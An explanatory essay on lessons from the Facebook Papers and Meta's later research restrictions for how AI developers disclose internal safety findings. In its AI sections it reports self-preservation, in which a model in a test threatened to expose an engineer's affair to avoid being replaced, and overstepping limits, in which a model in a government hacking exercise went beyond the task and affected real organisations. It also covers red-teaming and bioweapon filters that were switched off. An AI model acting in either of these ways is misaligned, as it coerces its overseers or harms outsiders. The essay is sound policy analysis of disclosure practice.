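# Lessons of the Facebook Papers for how AI developers disclose internal safety findings

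## What did Facebook know, and what did it tell the public?

The Facebook Papers are internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, took with her. In 2021 she gave them to the US Congress, the press and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that polices what listed companies tell their investors. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the first stories in mid-September 2021. Haugen revealed her name on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. At the end of October the company, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, renamed itself Meta. The documents covered many subjects, including political discourse and human trafficking, but much of the public anger was about Instagram's effect on teenagers.

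Haugen took a collection of internal findings, meaning results about a product's risks or harms that a company has produced or commissioned and can choose to keep private. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now hold such findings too, and their critics often cite Facebook as a warning. The warning is fair, but popular accounts make the research look stronger than it was and tend to obscure what the company did wrong.

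### The Instagram studies

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a working paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, lists 19 studies in the teen mental health documents that accompanied the SEC complaint. Several have little to do with harm. One surveyed 271 thirteen-year-olds about what they use apps for, and another followed 13 families to see how households start using Instagram. The argument over harm is based on perhaps half a dozen of the others.

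The "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive" of October 2019 combined three pieces of research. *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022), a paper by outside academics, reconstructs them from the slides. Instagram's researchers held two-hour focus groups with 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles, called eight of them back for an hour each, and ran an online survey of 1,221 Instagram users in the US and 1,282 in the UK. According to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary of the leaked studies by the campaign group Fairplay, recruiters built the focus groups around themes such as body image, low mood and loneliness, with a single baseline group for comparison, so the groups were not designed to represent teenagers in general.

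A month later the company's researchers circulated a second presentation, "Hard Life Moments", based on a survey of 22,410 users aged 13 and over in six countries. The survey's design explains most of the later dispute. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* says that each person answered six yes-or-no questions, picked at random from a longer list, about whether they had had a particular problem in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Anyone who said yes to at least one then answered detailed questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, worse or neither. Each step reduced the number of respondents. More than 1,000 people rated the severity of their sleep problems, but fewer than 200 did so for thoughts of suicide and self-injury. Fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered the detailed questions about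 body image.

The smallest of the well-known studies, from March 2020, covered about 25 people. According to Fairplay, researchers held focus groups with 15 female users aged 13 to 21 who had low self-esteem and a poor body image, collected five-day diaries from another ten users, and held half-hour interviews with seven of those ten. Senators of both parties later quoted the study's line that features of Instagram combine into a "perfect storm".

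Facebook's later studies were much larger. In a survey reported in February 2021, its researchers asked 50,590 people in ten countries how they compared their looks with what they saw on Instagram. For another study, they surveyed about 100,000 people in nine countries, surveyed some 15,000 of them again, and matched the answers with company logs of which celebrities, filters and "like" counts each person had seen. Facebook's public defence focused on the two presentations from 2019, especially the 40 teenagers, and the larger surveys got much less attention from either side.

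### What the percentages refer to

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made public the figures that people still quote. Facebook's head of research replied twelve days later in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). Readers can tell whom most of the figures describe from that reply and the notes Facebook later added to its slides.

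| Figure as usually quoted | Whom it describes | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram makes body-image issues worse for one in three teen girls | Girls who had just reported a body-image problem in the past 30 days | Hard Life Moments, 2019 |
| 13% of British and 6% of American teens trace a wish to kill themselves to Instagram | Teens who reported such thoughts, leaving out those who said none of their troubles began on Instagram | Deep Dive, 2019 |
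| One in five teens has thought about suicide or self-injury | UK respondents only, whatever the reason for the thoughts | Deep Dive, 2019 |
| 14% of American boys say Instagram makes them feel worse about themselves | American boys in the survey, all of them Instagram users; 50% said it made them feel better | Deep Dive, 2019 |
| 48% of teen girls often or always compare their appearance with others' on Instagram | Teen girls in a general survey of users in ten countries | Appearance survey, 2021 |

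Raychoudhury reports that 22% of the girls behind the first figure said Instagram made them feel better about their bodies and 45.5% said it made no difference. That leaves about 32.5%, or fewer than 50 girls, who said it made them feel worse. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points in each direction, and this sample was not random. The *Journal*'s article did say that the slide summarised research on girls "who experience the issues". Raychoudhury complained that the reporting had not made this explicit, but the slide's headline, which Facebook employees wrote, omitted the qualification.

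The percentages for suicidal thoughts are even smaller when calculated across everyone surveyed. Facebook explains in its notes on the Deep Dive that the chart excluded teenagers who had had some of the listed feelings but said none of them began on Instagram, and that this alone roughly doubled the percentages. Of the about 2,500 people surveyed, 16 said they had suicidal thoughts that started on the app, which is 0.6%, rounded by the company to 1%.

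The SEC seems to have received a similar error. According to the Harvard paper, the letter to the SEC said that 13.5% of teen girls on Instagram say it worsens thoughts of suicide and self-injury. Among girls who already struggled with such thoughts, Raychoudhury reported that 38% said Instagram made things better and 49% said it had no impact, which leaves 13% for worse. The 13.5% is almost certainly the same figure, without the statement that it covers only girls who already struggled with these thoughts. It can be based on only part of a group of fewer than 200 people of all ages.

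The 2021 survey's percentages describe users in general, so they avoid this problem. 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. This figure is much less well known than "one in three", but it is better evidence that Facebook had reason to worry.

### What the research could show about cause

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. A girl who says Instagram made her feel worse is reporting what she believes about the cause, and she may be wrong. The surveys covered only Instagram users, so they offer no comparison with teenagers who don't use it. Facebook also pointed out, with some justification, that teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more negative about many things besides Instagram. In 2020 the company linked survey answers to usage logs, which meant it didn't have to rely on people's memories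 of what they saw. But this method can't show whether fashion posts make girls dislike their bodies, since a girl who already dislikes her body may look for those posts.

The documents include one controlled experiment, called Project Daisy. For six weeks in late 2019, Instagram hid the number of likes on other people's posts from 12% of its monthly users and compared them with users who still saw the numbers. Because the company, not the user, decided who saw which version, differences between the groups can be attributed to the change. The differences were small. Negative social comparison fell by about 2%, according to the Harvard paper, and people with the new version cared less about likes. But in a 2020 presentation, employees told chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that they had seen no change in overall well-being.

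Facebook knew how to test for cause on a very large scale, and it did so for one feature. None of the 19 studies did the same for Instagram as a whole. They showed only that a substantial minority of teenage girls, and especially of those already in difficulty, believed Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Researchers found this repeatedly over two years, using quite different methods and samples. That gave the company good reason to investigate further, but nobody could have determined from the evidence in these documents how much harm the app was doing.

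Outside scientists have still not settled whether social media harms young people's mental health. Zuckerberg (2024) told the Senate that existing work had not shown a causal link, and cited a National Academies of Sciences review of more than 300 studies. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, use seven lines of evidence to argue that it does cause harm, and that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations.

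### Three different failures

Critics usually combine the complaints that Facebook did not publish its research, gave misleading answers, and failed to act. Each complaint rests on different evidence, and a company could be guilty of any one without the others.

Facebook's notes on the Deep Dive refer to a paper its own researchers had published on social comparison, but that paper was about Facebook, not Instagram. The company kept the Instagram studies internal. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt visited its headquarters in January 2020 for a briefing on its work against bullying and social pressure. He told the *Journal* that nobody suggested to him that internal research had shown a problem.

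On 4 August 2021, six weeks before the leak became public, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked Zuckerberg to release the research. Facebook declined, telling them that the work was proprietary and "kept confidential to promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally". Because Facebook refused openly, the senators at least knew that it was withholding something.

Facebook published its research late and only in part. On 29 September, the evening before a Senate hearing, it released the two 2019 presentations with notes on nearly every slide. Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity* reports that it did so only after the *Journal* had warned that it was about to publish them. The newspaper published six documents that night, and Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* (2021) noted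 that some of them were missing from Facebook's release. Raychoudhury said the company had released those two presentations because the *Journal* had mainly relied on them.

Many of Facebook's notes are correct, and some fix errors: two swapped labels on a slide about self-harm and suicide, and a truncated chart axis that made problems look more severe. In others, Facebook criticizes its staff for causal headlines, which it calls "myopic". It defends the research by saying that the intended readers understood its limits. That is plausible, but if so, it is hard to see why the company could not have published the results and their limits together two years earlier.

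The case against Facebook is strongest on its misleading answers, and it does not depend on the quality of the studies. In March 2021 a House committee asked Zuckerberg about children and mental health. He replied that the research "we've seen" was that using social apps to connect with people "can have positive mental-health benefits". Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2021) reported that he also said he did not think the research was conclusive. Both statements were defensible, but he left out the company's research on harm, which by the *Journal*'s account had been cited in a presentation given to him the year before. In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the research he had seen suggested the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small".

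According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the printed record of the September hearing, the August letter asked Facebook directly whether its own studies had ever shown that its products "can have a negative effect" on the mental health or well-being of children and teenagers. Facebook could honestly have answered yes for some users, based on what they reported themselves, and with many caveats. Its reply, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) dates to 17 August, was instead that it knew of no "consensus among studies or experts" on the point at which screen time becomes excessive.

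Blumenthal called this "simply untrue" at the hearing. Strictly speaking, it was probably true, since no such consensus existed, but the senators had not asked about screen time. In an October 2021 letter, he described the answers as "clearly evasive and misleading", which is more accurate. Facebook employees had already written in an internal review that "substantial evidence suggests" experiences on Instagram and Facebook worsen body dissatisfaction, but the August reply gave no indication of this finding.

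The company said much the same after the leak. Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told the subcommittee on 30 September that the research was "not a bombshell". At Haugen's hearing, Blackburn read out figures that she said Facebook had chosen not to share, including that 66% of teenage girls on Instagram experienced negative social comparison. The record of that hearing is a companion volume of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023).

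The most serious charge is that Facebook failed to act on its research, and the documents support this charge less evenly than the others. The Harvard paper counts 70 separate recommendations in the leaked studies. Facebook says it did use the research, and cites well-being guides, a control for sensitive content and a way to opt out of some advertising topics. Blumenthal dismissed such steps as small and marginal. Judging between them would require knowing how much good each rejected proposal would have done, and nobody had measured that for most of them.

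Project Daisy, Instagram's test of hiding likes, is the exception. The test cost Instagram about 1% of its revenue, give or take 0.9 points. The research team called the case for launching a "judgment call" and tentatively favoured going ahead in March 2020. A later internal document added the option of blocking the launch because it missed commercial targets. The feature arrived in May 2021, fourteen months late, as a setting that users had to turn on. The Harvard paper presents this as commerce overruling safety. The *Journal*'s reporters stressed that the project had done little for teenagers' well-being and that executives wanted it anyway because press and parents would approve. These accounts can both be right, since money probably delayed a change that was probably not worth very much.

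Staffing is a plainer example. In August 2021, the same month as the evasive letter, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, emailed Zuckerberg about growing political concern over young people's mental health. Fortune (2024), using emails released by Blumenthal's office, found no reply. Clegg sent a smaller proposal in November, but nothing appears to have come of it. The Harvard paper, which relies on press coverage, says Zuckerberg rejected a request for more investment that August, citing staffing constraints. In both accounts, a senior executive asked for more effort and did not get it. Whether weak evidence can justify such inaction is harder to judge than whether it can justify withholding the evidence from the public.

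### Frontier AI developers and what they hold

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws now define them by computing power and revenue. These companies hold two main kinds of internal findings.

One kind of internal safety finding comes from safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Before releasing a model, for instance, a developer might ask it many questions about growing a dangerous virus and have specialists judge whether the answers would help someone without training. Much of this work involves red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system produce harmful output to find its failures before or after release. Developers report selected results in a system card, a document they publish with the model to describe its safety evaluations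 and safeguards.

The other kind is user-harm research, which uses surveys, experiments or usage logs to study how a product affects the people who use it. A developer might ask several thousand users of its chatbot how lonely they feel, then match their answers to records of how many hours each spent talking to it. The Instagram studies were user-harm research, and the 2020 survey that Facebook matched to its logs had nearly the same design as the chatbot example.

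## Did exposure make Meta study harm less?

In October 2021, Zuckerberg promised his company would keep researching its effects on people "because it's the right thing to do". He said other companies avoid looking closely at their products in case they find something critics could use against them. Six weeks later, Meta's lawyers were cautioning researchers about sensitive subjects, including children. The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025) describes the lawyers' slides, which current and former employees gave to Congress.

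Many critics conclude that the leak taught Meta to avoid producing findings that would embarrass it if they became public. Their evidence comes mainly from six current and former Meta researchers. According to a statement by the researchers' lawyers, Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), they took their complaint to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law on children's online privacy. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. Both had studied safety in virtual reality (VR), where people wear headsets and meet others as animated figures.

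### What the researchers say happened

In the November 2021 slides, the lawyers suggested two ways to limit risk. Researchers could do the most sensitive work under attorney-client privilege, which lets clients withhold confidential communications with their lawyers from opponents in court. They could also choose their words carefully and leave terms such as "illegal" to the lawyers. Many companies give their staff similar advice.

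A January 2023 memo is harder to defend. In it, the lawyers told researchers to consider whether a survey question was likely to bring up "negative experiences or safety concerns". If it was, they might need to rephrase it or send the study for closer review. It is difficult to see how anyone could study safety well while steering survey participants away from their safety concerns.

The researchers say the lawyers went further in practice. Sattizahn (2025) says in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that he had to get a lawyer's approval for his plans, data and reports at every stage. In his later answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he says lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published after the leak.

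Sattizahn's main example is a survey of VR users he launched in January 2023, in which 44% reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes the 39% who reported rudeness, so it makes VR sound more dangerous than the details do. But 14% reported physical sexual advances, and harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn says a company lawyer then told him to remove all questions about emotional or psychological harm from his surveys. When he objected, he recalls, she answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." He also says Meta told him to describe the harms as common to the whole industry.

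Savage (2025), whose work concerned children, says in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that a lawyer told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing in VR, and that Meta would not let her measure how many were affected. Researchers turned instead to public app reviews and Facebook groups, where the Post reports that they found hundreds of allegations of grooming, bullying and simulated sexual acts. Reviews like these can show that something happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

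In April 2023, Sattizahn and a colleague interviewed a mother in western Germany. Her teenage son told them that adults in VR had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Both researchers say their boss ordered them to delete the recording and all written records of the teenager's claims. The internal report described only German parents' and teenagers' fears of grooming.

Meta neither confirmed nor disputed this. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, told the Washington Post that any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy law, which requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The researchers reply that the mother had consented, and that they neither interviewed the younger boy nor collected anything that would identify him. European law can cover what relatives say about an identifiable child, so Meta may have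 had some reason to worry about the recording. That doesn't explain why the report left out the allegation, which the researchers could have described without names.

Savage also proposed Project Horton, an international survey to find out what information parents and teenagers would provide to prove their ages. Earlier research had found that more than half of teenagers lied about their age on one of Meta's headsets. The company approved a budget of about $1 million, then cancelled the project in December 2022. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the printed record of the hearing, Savage says nobody explained why. The day before the hearing, the Post had reported that her boss cited the budget. Meta gives a different reason, saying it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*,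 Savage (2025) answers that the parental controls came out before the company approved the project, so they can't explain the cancellation.

Some of the restrictions applied to topics that the leaked Instagram studies had covered. In a sworn declaration, a researcher said that surveys of teenagers could not include questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. A group of senators quoted the declaration in a letter to Zuckerberg (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025) and asked Meta for every research proposal on minors that it had rejected or changed, with the reasons.

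### Meta's reply

Meta denies that it suppressed research. Lever called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The company says that its lawyers give advice but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to run. It says it changed its procedures after the leak to make research more accurate. Lever also said that since early 2022 Meta had approved almost 180 studies of social issues, including young people's safety, at Reality Labs, the division that makes the headsets (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

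Savage points out that approving a study is different from carrying it out, as Project Horton shows. Sattizahn says the six whistleblowers did many of the 180 studies themselves, under the restrictions they complain about. The bigger weakness of Meta's count is that Meta gave no figure for the years before the leak, so the count can't show whether research went up or down.

If Savage's account is right, Meta probably studied harm to children in VR more after the leak than before it. She says she was the first researcher Meta hired to study whether its VR software was safe for children, and that it hired her only in 2022, eight years after buying the headset maker Oculus. For this product, the criticism that lawyers limited what researchers could ask and write down is better supported than the criticism that Meta studied harm less.

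The evidence for that complaint is uneven. The slides and the memo are company documents, but the claims about the German deletion and the lawyer's remark rest mainly on the researchers' accounts, some of them given under oath. The Washington Post notes that some of the group's claims are supported only by their accounts.

It is also unclear how much of the change the leak caused. In March 2022 the FTC sent Meta a legal demand for information about its compliance with children's privacy law, and by October 2022 the company faced a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Savage says the lawyers' scrutiny kept getting stricter, and that she could not have published her early 2022 reports a year later. A growing fear of regulators and courts would explain this at least as well as a reaction to Haugen, although her leak probably helped bring on the regulatory attention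 and lawsuits. Some of the reluctance may predate the leak, if plaintiffs are right that Meta cut short Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook.

### Can the lawyers' advice stay secret?

Separate evidence about the lawyers came from a lawsuit that the District of Columbia filed against Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, Meta produced four documents and then took them back, claiming privilege. On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ordered Meta to return them (*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*).

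The four documents date from November 2022 to July 2023. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. The third concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. In the fourth, researchers discussed legal advice about a presentation they had planned to give executives on harmful content that teenagers saw. Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine. Its claim that lawyers never edit results may be true in the narrow sense that the lawyers told researchers what to remove and did not remove it themselves.

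Williams assumed for the sake of argument that the documents were privileged, and she rejected the District's claim that Meta had given up the privilege by making public statements about its research. But she applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from advice that a client uses to further a crime, a fraud or, as she read it, other serious misconduct that undermines the court process. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in the federal lawsuits. In a footnote, she stressed that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so.

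Other judges disagreed with her about the same four documents. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed with NetChoice in support of Meta, quotes two California rulings from January 2026. A federal judge, who had sworn statements from the employees involved, found that the versions from before and after the legal advice both still existed. *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026) reports that the judge let Meta keep certain communications confidential provided it produced complete versions of the documents. *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal magistrate judge again refused to apply the exception but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck.

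The California state court ruled more broadly. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on what to research, how to describe the results and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The Chamber and NetChoice argue that such advice is routine, and that under Williams's reasoning almost any advice about reducing legal risk could lose its protection.

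Williams had refused to reconsider her order earlier that January (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026). The District's highest court let the order stand in July 2026, but the appeal judges said they would intervene only if the evidence "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026). Letting the order stand under that standard fell well short of endorsing her conclusion.

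Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* quotes Meta's response to the original order that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". The federal ruling in California supports this for the documents in dispute. However, if lawyers persuade a team not to run a study, there are no findings to destroy, and under the California state ruling the company can keep that conversation private.

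### Why a company might prefer not to know

A small model with invented numbers shows why a company might respond to exposure in this way. Suppose a study leads to a fix worth 4 units to the company, whatever the overall result. The result has a 50% chance of being bad, and a bad result that leaks costs the company 20 units. If bad results leak 30% of the time, the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 3, so the company gains by running the study. If they leak 50% of the time, the expected cost is 5 and the company does better not to run it. The company breaks even when 40% of bad results leak. If only bad results led to a fix, the expected benefit would be 2 and the break-even leak rate would be 20%.

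Now suppose a regulator fines the company 2 units for skipping the study. At a 50% chance of a leak, the company still loses 1 by running the study, but it would lose 2 by skipping it, so it runs the study. Even if every bad result were certain to leak, a fine of just over 6 would be enough. If the regulator caught only half the companies that skipped the study, it would have to double these fines.

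The company could also run the study without the awkward questions. Suppose this cuts the chance of a bad result from 50% to 10%, and the value of the study from 4 to 3.

| What the company does | Expected gain, 30% chance of a leak | Expected gain, 50% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Full study | 1 | −1 |
| No study, no penalty | 0 | 0 |
| No study, penalty of 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Study without the awkward questions | 2.4 | 2 |

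With these numbers, the narrower study is the company's best choice in both columns. A penalty for not studying doesn't change that, because the narrower study avoids the penalty and still leaves out the questions whose answers the company would rather not know. To get the full study at a 50% chance of a leak, the regulator would have to set a penalty of more than 3 units for leaving out those questions, so it would need to know what a proper study looks like.

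This is close to what Sattizahn and Savage describe. Removing questions about emotional harm makes a bad result less likely. Working under privilege makes the result less likely to come out in court, and careful wording reduces the damage if it does. In the model, the narrower study becomes the better choice once the chance of a leak passes 12.5%, so a company might start to trim its research long before it had reason to stop. The model leaves out conscience and the possibility that a harm will grow because nobody measured it, both of which are reasons to do the full study.

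### The pressure on AI developers

AI developers face a version of this choice whenever they decide what to put in a system card. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page card for a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, its researchers placed the model in an invented company and gave it access to emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer shut it down. However realistic the test was, Anthropic chose to publish a result that was bound to make alarming headlines.

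*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the reaction. Headlines announced that the model would scheme and deceive. Much of the anger on social media was about another test, in which the model reported unethical use to the authorities, and some people said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman thought other companies would probably disclose less to avoid the same reaction. Before the launch, an Anthropic product manager had told her the company hoped its openness would push rivals to be safer, in a "race to the top".

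In the model, the answer depends on how much a company loses by volunteering a bad result. Suppose it loses 6, well below the 20 it loses from a leak, because it can explain the finding and nobody can accuse it of a cover-up. At a 50% chance of a leak, the company then gains 1 from a study it publishes and loses 1 from the same study kept secret. If public anger pushed the loss from volunteering above 8, publishing would no longer be worthwhile. That makes Goldman's worry reasonable, but she offers only a prediction, with no example of a company that held something back because of the episode. Her two examples of weak disclosure both came before it. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and in April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

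Developers also kept publishing. OpenAI opened a public web page on its safety evaluations that same May. In June 2025 Anthropic released a larger set of blackmail tests on 16 models from several developers. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Anthropic also openly supported SB 53, a California law signed that September that requires frontier developers to be more transparent, and by December it was about to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic probably would not have done all this if it regretted its candour. It may also have had a commercial reason to back the law, since a developer that publishes awkward results loses less if its rivals have to publish too.

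This is good evidence that the reaction did not silence Anthropic, but weaker evidence about other developers, the ones Goldman worried about. It also can't rule out the less visible change that Meta's researchers describe, because a developer could drop its most awkward tests and still publish long system cards about the rest.

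## How far does the comparison with AI safety testing hold?

Outsiders are more likely to notice that a developer has dropped an awkward test if they can run a similar one themselves. Anyone with an account can question a released chatbot, but nobody outside Facebook could see which posts Instagram had shown to which girls. Some of AI developers' findings also rely on data that only the developers can see, and the comparison with Facebook fits these much better than it fits findings that outsiders could reproduce.

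### Five kinds of finding

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives typical results. The two are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. In two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic ran some of these tests on an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Outsiders can't get that version, but they can test the models on sale. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* concludes that existing models can guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

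Tests of a model's tendencies, such as Anthropic's blackmail test, measure what it does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published this result itself in August 2026. An ordinary customer could not have repeated the test, because AISI had a version of the model without the usual safeguards against hacking.

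Tests of safeguards check whether a model's filters and refusals hold when people try to get round them. Outsiders can try this on a released product, although *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage it. They cannot find faults in systems they have no access to. Anthropic disclosed one such fault in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), its bioweapon filters were off for eleven months on platforms that about 50,000 people used to test and rate models. The setting that turned them off also stopped suspicious conversations from reaching any reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read the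 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

The fourth kind is user-harm research, and the fifth is the logs, incident reports and assessments of models used only inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports on one such model, which appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public one. There may be others. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

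| Kind of finding | Who outside could reproduce it | Harm from publishing everything | Commercial effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Anyone, in part, using the released model; the version without safeguards stays inside | High: details could help someone make a weapon | Mixed: safeguards cost money, but the result also shows a powerful product |
| Tests of tendencies | Anyone, if the model is on sale and the developer describes the test | Usually low, though future models may train on the test and spoil it | Mostly hurts |
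| Tests of safeguards | Skilled outsiders, for the released product only | High until the developer fixes the weakness | Hurts |
| Research on users | Academics can run surveys, but not match them to logs or alter the product | Low once personal details are out | Hurts |
| Records of internal use | Nobody, unless the company invites them | Moderate: trade secrets, and details that could help someone evade monitoring | Mostly hurts, though it can also advertise a strong unreleased model |

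### Where AI testing differs

Facebook's researchers asked current users how they felt. A capability test measures what somebody with bad intentions could do with a model, so it can give an alarming result when nobody has been hurt. A developer that withholds such a result is concealing a possible harm, which could be far greater than any in the Instagram studies but may never happen. This distinction is less clear than it was a year or two ago. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that Anthropic has now described real cases in which scientific researchers used its models for that purpose, and AISI's hacking exercise caused harm during the test itself.

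Outsiders can also test a chatbot more easily than they could test Instagram's feed. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, then change one word and measure how the answers differ. Instagram's ranking system chose posts for each person using that person's history, so nobody outside the company could recreate a particular 14-year-old's feed.

This advantage is smaller for tests that developers report themselves. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and complain that model reports often omit basic details of method. They add that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the developer tested a private version of the model.

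*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's September tests, suggests how much a reader can learn from a good system card. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't replace the rare experts needed to create a novel weapon. But they noted that only three experts had rated its help with chemical weapons, and that two had compared it to a knowledgeable specialist while the third had given it zero. They also estimated that in one task Anthropic gave human participants two to ten times the resources it gave the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They could not check the unpublished evidence, and they saw no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone independent to do so. Still, outsiders could not have written even this much about the Instagram studies before the leak, because they didn't know what the studies contained.

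AI developers now customarily publish system cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and hacking. Facebook had no such custom to follow in 2019. But the contents of system cards vary. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported a controlled trial of whether its model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Each group in that trial had eight to ten members.

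The custom also covers models better than the people who use them. Anthropic's September card includes tests of how the model responds to messages about suicide and eating disorders. Those tests can catch a dangerous answer, but they can't show how the person who received it was doing a month later.

AI developers have more legal reason than Facebook had to withhold findings about their users. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, note that Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Legal experts largely agree that chatbots will not get this protection, because the company's own product produces the words. Carozza and Nossel both sit on the board that reviews Meta's content decisions.

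### Results that would help an attacker

Facebook told senators that confidentiality encouraged frank discussion. AI developers can sometimes rightly argue that disclosing a safety finding could help someone commit mass murder. Facebook could not have made that argument about its research on body image.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, sorts biological findings into three tiers. It recommends that developers generally publish the research question, the broad method and the main results, but share detailed threat scenarios only with trusted experts and governments. They should disclose specific weaknesses in a model only to those who can act on them until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period, perhaps 12 months, has passed. Drawing on experience in online safety at TikTok, Vykhrest (2025) similarly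 argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that companies should publish their failures without being reckless about vulnerabilities.

The Forum lets the tier depend on the result. If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. According to the brief, some experts want extra openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Each rule makes sense separately, but together they mean that developers disclose much more detail about reassuring results than about alarming ones. An outsider can't easily tell this from a company choosing which findings to release according to whether they suit it.

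Developers also give reasons other than danger for withholding information. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company also removed proprietary information and preliminary analyses. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave two grounds for redaction, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity that no public benefit outweighed. Facebook could have justified withholding its research by calling it commercially sensitive or preliminary.

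An independent reader can help separate these reasons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show the sensitive details to a third party, such as a government institute, and include its statement in the report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, filled much of this role for Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read the full version and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

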